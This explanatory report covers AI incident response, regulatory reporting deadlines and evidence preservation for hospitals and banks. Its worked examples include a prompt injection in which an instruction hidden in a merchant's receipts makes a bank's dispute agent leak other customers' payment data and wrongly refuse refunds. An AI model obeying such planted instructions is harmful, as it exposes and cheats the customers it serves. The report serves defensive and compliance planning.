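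Older plans can fill some gaps. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *HSCC Cyber Working Group 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists a coordinated incident response plan from 2023 and two documents from 2024, a playbook for manufacturers and a checklist for executives. The Coalition for Health AI is developing security playbooks and a risk assessment tool. *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks* (Hughes, 2026) reports that nearly 100 people from health systems, insurers and other companies joined the effort, which aims to publish by the end of 2026.

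### AI that nobody monitors

These plans help only with systems the hospital knows about and monitors. Geller (2026), in *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools as shadow AI leads to breaches*, describes a 17 November report by the security company DNSFilter, which found that health care firms rely on AI systems they do not monitor carefully. Providers recognise some of the risks, such as staff misusing AI tools, but do too little to make sure the tools work properly.

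DNSFilter sells software that blocks websites, including AI sites, so it benefits from this conclusion. Unapproved AI also may not cause all the breaches linked to it. When a nurse pastes a patient's history into an unapproved chatbot, that can itself be a breach. But if hospitals with many unapproved tools also suffer more break-ins, weak security in general may cause both.

The finding about monitoring matters more for patient safety, because even an approved deterioration alert can become less accurate for months if nobody compares its predictions with patient outcomes. The Council suggests tracking how often clinicians override a system and giving them an easy way to report bad outputs, separate from ordinary IT requests. A nurse who has to wait 20 minutes for the help desk probably won't report a strange score.

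Blocking unapproved AI can disrupt work that the hospital didn't know depended on it. If half the doctors on a ward secretly use a chatbot to draft discharge summaries, blocking it on a Friday afternoon could delay discharges, and the hospital would have no fallback ready. Unless patient data is leaking, the hospital should first ask staff what they use the tool for, then offer an approved alternative and announce a date for the block.

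### What a small hospital can do

A hospital with 25 beds may have no security team, but it also has less work to do. Scoring 25 patients by hand six times a day takes five hours of nursing time daily, compared with 80 hours at the large hospital. A small hospital also has fewer AI systems to list, and the person who lists them may know everyone who uses them.

For hospitals with fewer than 200 beds, the Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends giving AI oversight to an existing committee, such as the one for patient safety, and naming one part-time coordinator. The hospital can rely partly on the vendor's independent security tests and test for itself how the product connects to local systems. It should still have basic contract terms, trained staff and an incident playbook with a kill switch.

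Some of the Council's other advice is too demanding for such a hospital. The governance guide sets a high maturity level for organisations that use high-risk AI, including regular audits and quarterly reviews of applicable rules. A hospital with one IT employee is unlikely to reach that level, and going without a deterioration alert for that reason could also harm patients. A reasonable minimum would be one page for each AI system, with the vendor's emergency number, the steps for switching the system off, the fallback and the name of the person who decides. Staff should keep a printed copy on the ward.

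Hospitals can get free help with the rest. ASPR (2026), the emergency preparedness arm of HHS, recommends the department's voluntary cybersecurity goals, which prioritise multi-factor authentication, an inventory, prompt patching and incident planning. It also offers guidance on downtime procedures and a tool for measuring progress. GNYHA's *Cyber Disruption Toolkit* (2024), from a New York hospital association, covers preparation, response and recovery for clinical and other teams, and hospitals can adapt it to their size. In October 2026 the White House and HHS launched a pilot programme called Project Lifeline 250. In *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*, Geller (2026) says the pilot could provide lessons for the whole country.

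A small hospital is most vulnerable where it has no backup. If its only X-ray machine stops, the nearest other one may be an hour away by ambulance. Before it buys an AI-enabled machine, the hospital should ask the manufacturer to show that the machine still takes X-rays with the AI switched off and the network cable unplugged.

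## Reporting incidents and keeping evidence

Whether a bank or hospital must report a fault usually depends on the fault's consequences, and often on when somebody understood them. No rule in force requires a report simply because AI was involved.

### What makes a fault reportable

US banks must tell their federal regulator about incidents that seriously disrupt their services, whatever the cause. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021) gives a failed system upgrade that causes widespread outages as one example. A bank could therefore have to report a faulty AI update even if no attacker was involved.

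Other rules cover the exposure of personal data and can apply even when every service is running normally. Listed companies must also disclose cybersecurity incidents that a reasonable investor would consider important. Device rules and the EU's AI Act cover harm to people, including discrimination and other violations of fundamental rights.

An incident may meet several of these tests or, even if the attack succeeded, none of them. In the earlier worked example, a merchant's hidden instruction made the dispute agent wrongly refuse 19 refunds worth $4,560. The attack exposed no customer data, disrupted no major service and cost too little to matter to investors. The bank owed the customers their refunds, but it probably would not have had to report the incident under any of the US rules below.

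Near misses usually go unreported. The US banking agencies count an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm to an information system or the information in it. Device manufacturers face a stricter rule. If an X-ray machine's AI fails to flag a collapsed lung but a radiologist notices it in time, the hospital does not have to report the malfunction to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the manufacturer does if a recurrence would be likely to cause a death or serious injury.

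### Deadlines and recipients

| Rule | Trigger | When the clock starts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banking agencies | Material disruption of banking services, a major business line or financial stability, or a reasonable likelihood of it | The bank determines that this has occurred | 36 hours | The bank's main federal regulator |
| New York financial cybersecurity rule | An incident that another authority must hear about, that is likely to harm operations materially, or that puts ransomware in a material part of the firm's systems | The firm determines that this has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours for an extortion payment | New York's Department of Financial Services |
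| SEC Form 8-K | A cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | The company determines that it is material | Four business days | The public |
| HIPAA | Impermissible access to, or use or disclosure of, unsecured patient data, unless compromise is unlikely | Someone on the staff knows, or would have known with reasonable diligence | 60 days; for fewer than 500 patients, the government can wait until 60 days after the year ends | Patients and the health department (HHS); also the media if more than 500 residents of one state are affected |
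| FDA, for hospitals | A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury | Medical staff become aware | 10 working days | The manufacturer; also the FDA for a death |
| FDA, for manufacturers | The same, or a malfunction likely to cause such harm if repeated | An employee becomes aware | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed | The FDA |
| EU's DORA | A major technology incident, under set thresholds | The firm classifies it as major | 4 hours, and normally within 24 hours of awareness; further reports follow | The national financial authority |
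| EU's GDPR | A personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The organisation becomes aware | 72 hours, where feasible | The data protection authority; also the people affected if the risk is high |
| EU's AI Act, Article 73 (in practice, not yet) | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | The provider finds a likely causal link | At once, and within 15 days of awareness; 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest disruptions | The market surveillance authority |

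The online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) still included the 36-hour rule in June 2026. Other rules in the table may change. US banking groups petitioned the SEC in 2025 to withdraw its 2023 disclosure rule, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and limiting it to high-risk breaches. A bank should check the current text before it programs any of these deadlines into a playbook.

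The rules also differ on whether an incident must involve an attacker. New York's rule covers acts or attempts to get into a system, disrupt it or misuse it, so a leak caused by a model's error alone may fall outside it. The federal banking rule covers incidents from any cause, and the SEC counts accidental exposure of customer data. The bank may not know at first whether there was an attacker, so it has to prepare for both possibilities.

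The federal rule also requires a company that provides certain services to a bank to notify the bank as soon as possible after determining that an incident has materially disrupted, or is likely to materially disrupt, those services for four hours or more. If a model keeps answering on time but starts giving wrong answers, its provider could argue that nothing was disrupted, so the contract should cover that case.

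### Two rules that are still to come

Article 73 of the AI Act puts the main reporting duty on the provider, usually the vendor. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their providers' duties. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products such as medical devices.

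The amendment did not postpone Article 73, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are not yet in effect. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the two later dates for incident reporting as well in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. Using the later dates is more sensible, although the amendment could have been clearer.

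Even then, Article 73 will add less than its wording suggests. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2030. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that in sectors with equivalent reporting rules, only violations of fundamental rights must be reported under Article 73. An injury caused by an AI medical device would be reported under the device rules instead.

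Under the draft guidance, the hospital could still acquire the vendor's reporting duty if the vendor doesn't answer within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. The hospital therefore has a legal as well as a practical reason to have an emergency phone number for the vendor.

The United States has yet to finalise its own incident reporting rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Covered organisations would have to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing they had occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and sent it to the White House on 1 October 2026. The rule was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino,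 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, but others can do so voluntarily.

### The dispute agent exposes customer data

Suppose the bank has a New York charter, a parent company listed in the US and a subsidiary in Ireland that uses the same dispute agent. The agent can write freely to merchants. An instruction hidden in one merchant's receipts makes the agent include details of other customers' payments in its letters. All times below are in one time zone.

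| Time | What happens | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 22:00 | Software flags a letter that lists unrelated payments, and removes the agent's tool for writing to merchants | Probably none |
| Wednesday 07:30 | An analyst opens the alert | None yet |
| Wednesday 09:00 | The analyst confirms that customers' data have left the bank | The parent must assess materiality without unreasonable delay |
| Wednesday 14:00 | The team finds 1,200 affected customers and tells the Irish subsidiary that 90 are its own | GDPR report due Saturday 14:00; DORA's outer limit is Thursday 14:00 |
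| Wednesday 17:00 | The subsidiary classifies the incident as major | First DORA report due Wednesday 21:00 |
| Thursday 10:00 | Lawyers conclude that the bank must notify a state attorney general | New York report due Sunday 10:00 |
| Monday 11:00 | The parent's disclosure committee decides that the incident is not material | None; otherwise, an SEC filing would be due Friday |

The first report is due only four hours after the subsidiary classifies the incident, so its staff need a template and a contact list in advance. New York's reporting period starts later because the duty to notify another authority makes the incident reportable there.

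The 36-hour federal reporting deadline does not apply because the bank's services keep running, even though the leak is serious for 1,200 people. Under older guidance from the same agencies, a bank should tell its regulator as soon as possible about unauthorised access to sensitive customer information. If the letters included account numbers, for instance, the bank would probably have to notify its regulator anyway.

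Containing an incident could itself start the federal notification period. If the bank halted the fraud model that screens all its payments, and customers could not pay for most of a day, the halt would have caused the disruption. The bank should therefore tell the person who handles notifications about a decision to halt the model at the same time as it tells the engineers.

Classification under DORA is the most debatable step. Ninety customers fall below the client threshold for a major incident, but an incident can also be major if someone successfully gains malicious access to a system that supports critical services and this may cause data losses. The merchant sent a file that the bank had asked for, and the agent read it, but he never logged in. Whether that counts as unauthorised access is unsettled, so a cautious firm would report it.

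### The scribe alters patients' notes

The next timeline begins with a vendor's update that makes the scribe overwrite doses in earlier notes. No attacker is involved. The last two columns compare a US hospital with one in the EU.

| Time | What happens | US clock | EU clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 June 2026 | The vendor installs the update | None | None |
| Thursday 4 June, 08:00 | Software detects changed doses and stops the scribe from saving to the record | Probably none | Probably none |
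| Thursday 4 June, 11:00 | A pharmacist confirms that 37 notes contain doses no doctor entered | None | GDPR report due Sunday 7 June, 11:00, if this is a breach of security |
| Friday 5 June, 15:00 | A doctor links a patient's serious injury to an altered dose | Only if the scribe is a device: hospital's report due 22 June | Device rules, only if the scribe is a device |
| Monday 8 June, 10:00 | The hospital finds that four notes also contained another patient's history, and that patients had read them online | HIPAA: patients by 7 August, HHS by 1 March 2027 | GDPR report due Thursday 11 June, 10:00, if the clock is not already running |

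In the US, the injury may not lead to any federal report, even though it is the worst part of the incident. HIPAA's breach rule concerns who obtained or used patient data, so a wrong dose in the right patient's note is not by itself a breach. The FDA's reporting rule applies only if the scribe is a medical device. Many states require hospitals to report some serious medical errors, but the requirements vary.

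The GDPR counts the alteration of personal data as a breach only if a breach of security led to it. If an attacker had changed the doses, that would clearly qualify. A change caused by a vendor's faulty update could be argued either way, as a failure by the hospital to protect its records from accidental change or as merely bad software. The hospital doesn't have to settle the question if it reports within 72 hours of the pharmacist's finding.

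The hospital's records can also determine whether the incident counts as a HIPAA breach. HIPAA presumes that an impermissible disclosure is a breach unless the organisation shows a low probability that anyone compromised the data. A hospital without an access log has little evidence to rebut that presumption. If the log shows that nobody opened the four notes before the hospital corrected them, the hospital may not have to notify anyone.

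### Whether an alert counts as awareness

In both timelines, software acted hours before a person understood what had happened. None of the triggers in the table specifies whether a conclusion reached by software counts as the organisation's own, though some are more open to dispute on this point than others.

The US banking rule gives a bank 36 hours to report a serious incident, starting when the bank determines that one has occurred. The agencies first proposed starting the clock when a bank believed "in good faith" that an incident had occurred, but changed this because commenters found the wording too subjective. They allow a bank a reasonable amount of time after learning of an incident to make the determination. Greenberg Traurig's *Federal Banking Regulators Issue 36 Hour Cybersecurity Breach Notification Requirement* (2022) contrasts this trigger with those in other breach laws.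 An alert alone does not start the 36 hours. The case is harder when a bank's playbook lets software classify incidents by itself, because the bank has then arguably delegated the determination.

European data protection authorities consider an organization aware of a breach under the GDPR once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. They allow a short investigation first but expect it to begin promptly. If a regulator decided that the bank became aware at the time of Tuesday's alert, its GDPR report would be due on Friday at 22:00, 16 hours earlier than in the timeline.

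HIPAA is the least forgiving about unread alerts, because the clock can start when the hospital would have known with reasonable diligence. A regulator could argue that the alert on 4 June should have led staff to check the notes for other errors that day. Patients would then have to hear by 3 August instead of 7 August. If the vendor acts as the hospital's agent in the legal sense, the vendor's knowledge counts as the hospital's too. (The law of agency concerns people and companies, so an AI agent is not an agent in this sense.)

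FDA rules refer to what employees know, which seems to exclude an alert that nobody has read. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 discusses when a provider becomes aware of an incident, but the Commission had not published the final version by late July 2026.

Automatic containment is not always strong evidence that the bank was aware of an incident, because software often acts on unlikely alerts when a mistake would do little harm. In the earlier example, the bank revoked the dispute agent's credential at once if an alert was more than 0.4% likely to be real, which is far below reasonable certainty. Halting the fraud model required a probability of 80%, so an automatic halt would be much better evidence that the bank knew something was wrong.

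The bank should therefore record the estimated probability of an attack and the threshold with each automatic action. A log entry that reads "attack confirmed, credential revoked" could mislead readers if the estimate was 5%. The playbook should also set a deadline for human review, perhaps one hour, because a short gap between alert and confirmation leaves little room for dispute. At the bank in the timeline, nobody opened the alert for nine and a half hours.

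Reporting early is often the easiest choice. The US banking agencies accept a phone call or email with no set content and generally don't expect to penalise a bank that reports by mistake, so a bank can notify them on weak evidence. Its parent company should be more certain before filing with the SEC, because the filing is public and can move the share price.

### What an outsider needs to reconstruct a decision

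A regulator, a court or an injured patient's lawyer may examine an incident a year later, without access to the system as it was at the time. The records must be clear and complete enough for them to understand the incident without help from the people who built the system.

| Question | Evidence | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| Which system decided? | Model release and settings, standing instructions, software versions | The provider keeps a model's name but changes the model behind it |
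| What did it read? | The complete prompt as the model received it, with retrieved text and memory entries | The log has only the user's message |
| What did it do? | Each tool call and its result, checked against the payment ledger or patient record | The log has only the agent's own account |
| Who allowed it? | The approver's identity, the time and what was on the screen | The log has only the word "approved" |
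| What did the response software do? | The alert, its score, the playbook version and every action, including failed ones | The tool overwrites its log when it restarts |

A record of what the reviewer saw on screen matters because a reviewer who approved a wrong refusal may have acted reasonably on a summary that the merchant's PDF had distorted.

The response tool's own actions belong in the same chronology. If a note disappears from the dispute agent's memory at 10:16, an outsider needs the tool's log to tell whether the attacker deleted it to hide the attack or the tool deleted it as part of a repair. The systems' clocks must also agree, or a refund may appear to have left the bank before anyone approved it.

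If the records don't show why the agent refused a refund, asking it afterwards doesn't fill the gap. The model generates a new answer from the text it now receives, and that answer may sound convincing even if it doesn't match what happened.

### Protecting the records against alteration

A file's hash, or fingerprint, gives no protection if an intruder can replace both the file and the hash. A hash chain makes this harder by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

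hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

Here H is the hash function, and hₙ is the hash stored with entry n. If someone changes entry 400 in a log of 1,000, its hash changes, and so do the 600 hashes after it. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find that it no longer matches.

Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all 600 hashes and leave a chain that looks correct. If the bank sends the latest hash and the number of entries to an independent timestamping service every ten minutes, an intruder could rewrite only the entries added since the last transfer without being detected. Storage that blocks changes for a fixed period adds protection, as long as the administrators of the AI system and its response tool can't shorten that period.

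A bank or hospital must be able to delete confidential text when its retention period ends. It can do this without breaking the hash chain by storing the text elsewhere and putting only the text's hash in the chain. The hash should also cover a random value stored with the text. Otherwise, someone could recover a short entry, such as a dose, by hashing every plausible dose until one matched. When an incident begins, the organisation must suspend routine deletion of the text.

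None of this shows that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If the agent logged a letter as sent but the mail system rejected it, the chain will preserve the error. Investigators should compare the log with records that the agent can't write to, such as the mail server's.

### Why running the model again may not reproduce the output

A language model produces text one piece, or token, at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so two runs with the same input can produce different decisions. Saving the random seed, the number that starts the random sequence, helps reproduce a decision only if everything else stays the same.

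Setting the software to always pick the most probable token removes the deliberate randomness, but the same input can still produce different outputs. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can affect the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the order of additions can depend on how many arrive at once. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is picked, and the rest of the output may then change too.

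If each token has a 99.9% chance of being the same in a second run, a 700-token letter has only about a 50% chance (0.999⁷⁰⁰) of coming out identical. This calculation makes the simplifying assumption that the chances are independent, but comparing the letters from two runs is clearly a poor test of whether the log is genuine.

By the time investigators try to reproduce the incident, the provider may also have retired the model, the retrieval store may hold newer documents, and a payment look-up will return the refund issued after the incident. Investigators can avoid some of these problems by replaying saved tool results instead of calling the live systems.

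Repeated runs can still help find causes. Suppose the bank runs the saved case 200 times with the merchant's PDF and 200 times without it. The agent refuses the refund in 62 of the runs with the PDF and 3 of the runs without it. This is strong evidence that the PDF makes refusals more likely. It can't prove that the PDF caused this particular refusal, since the agent sometimes refuses without it, but Article 73 requires only a reasonable likelihood of a causal link.

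These tests need an unaltered copy, but the provider may want to repair the system at once. Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Latham & Watkins note that the first report may be incomplete. A provider could therefore remove the faulty tool, save a copy that still runs, send a short first report and then begin the repair.
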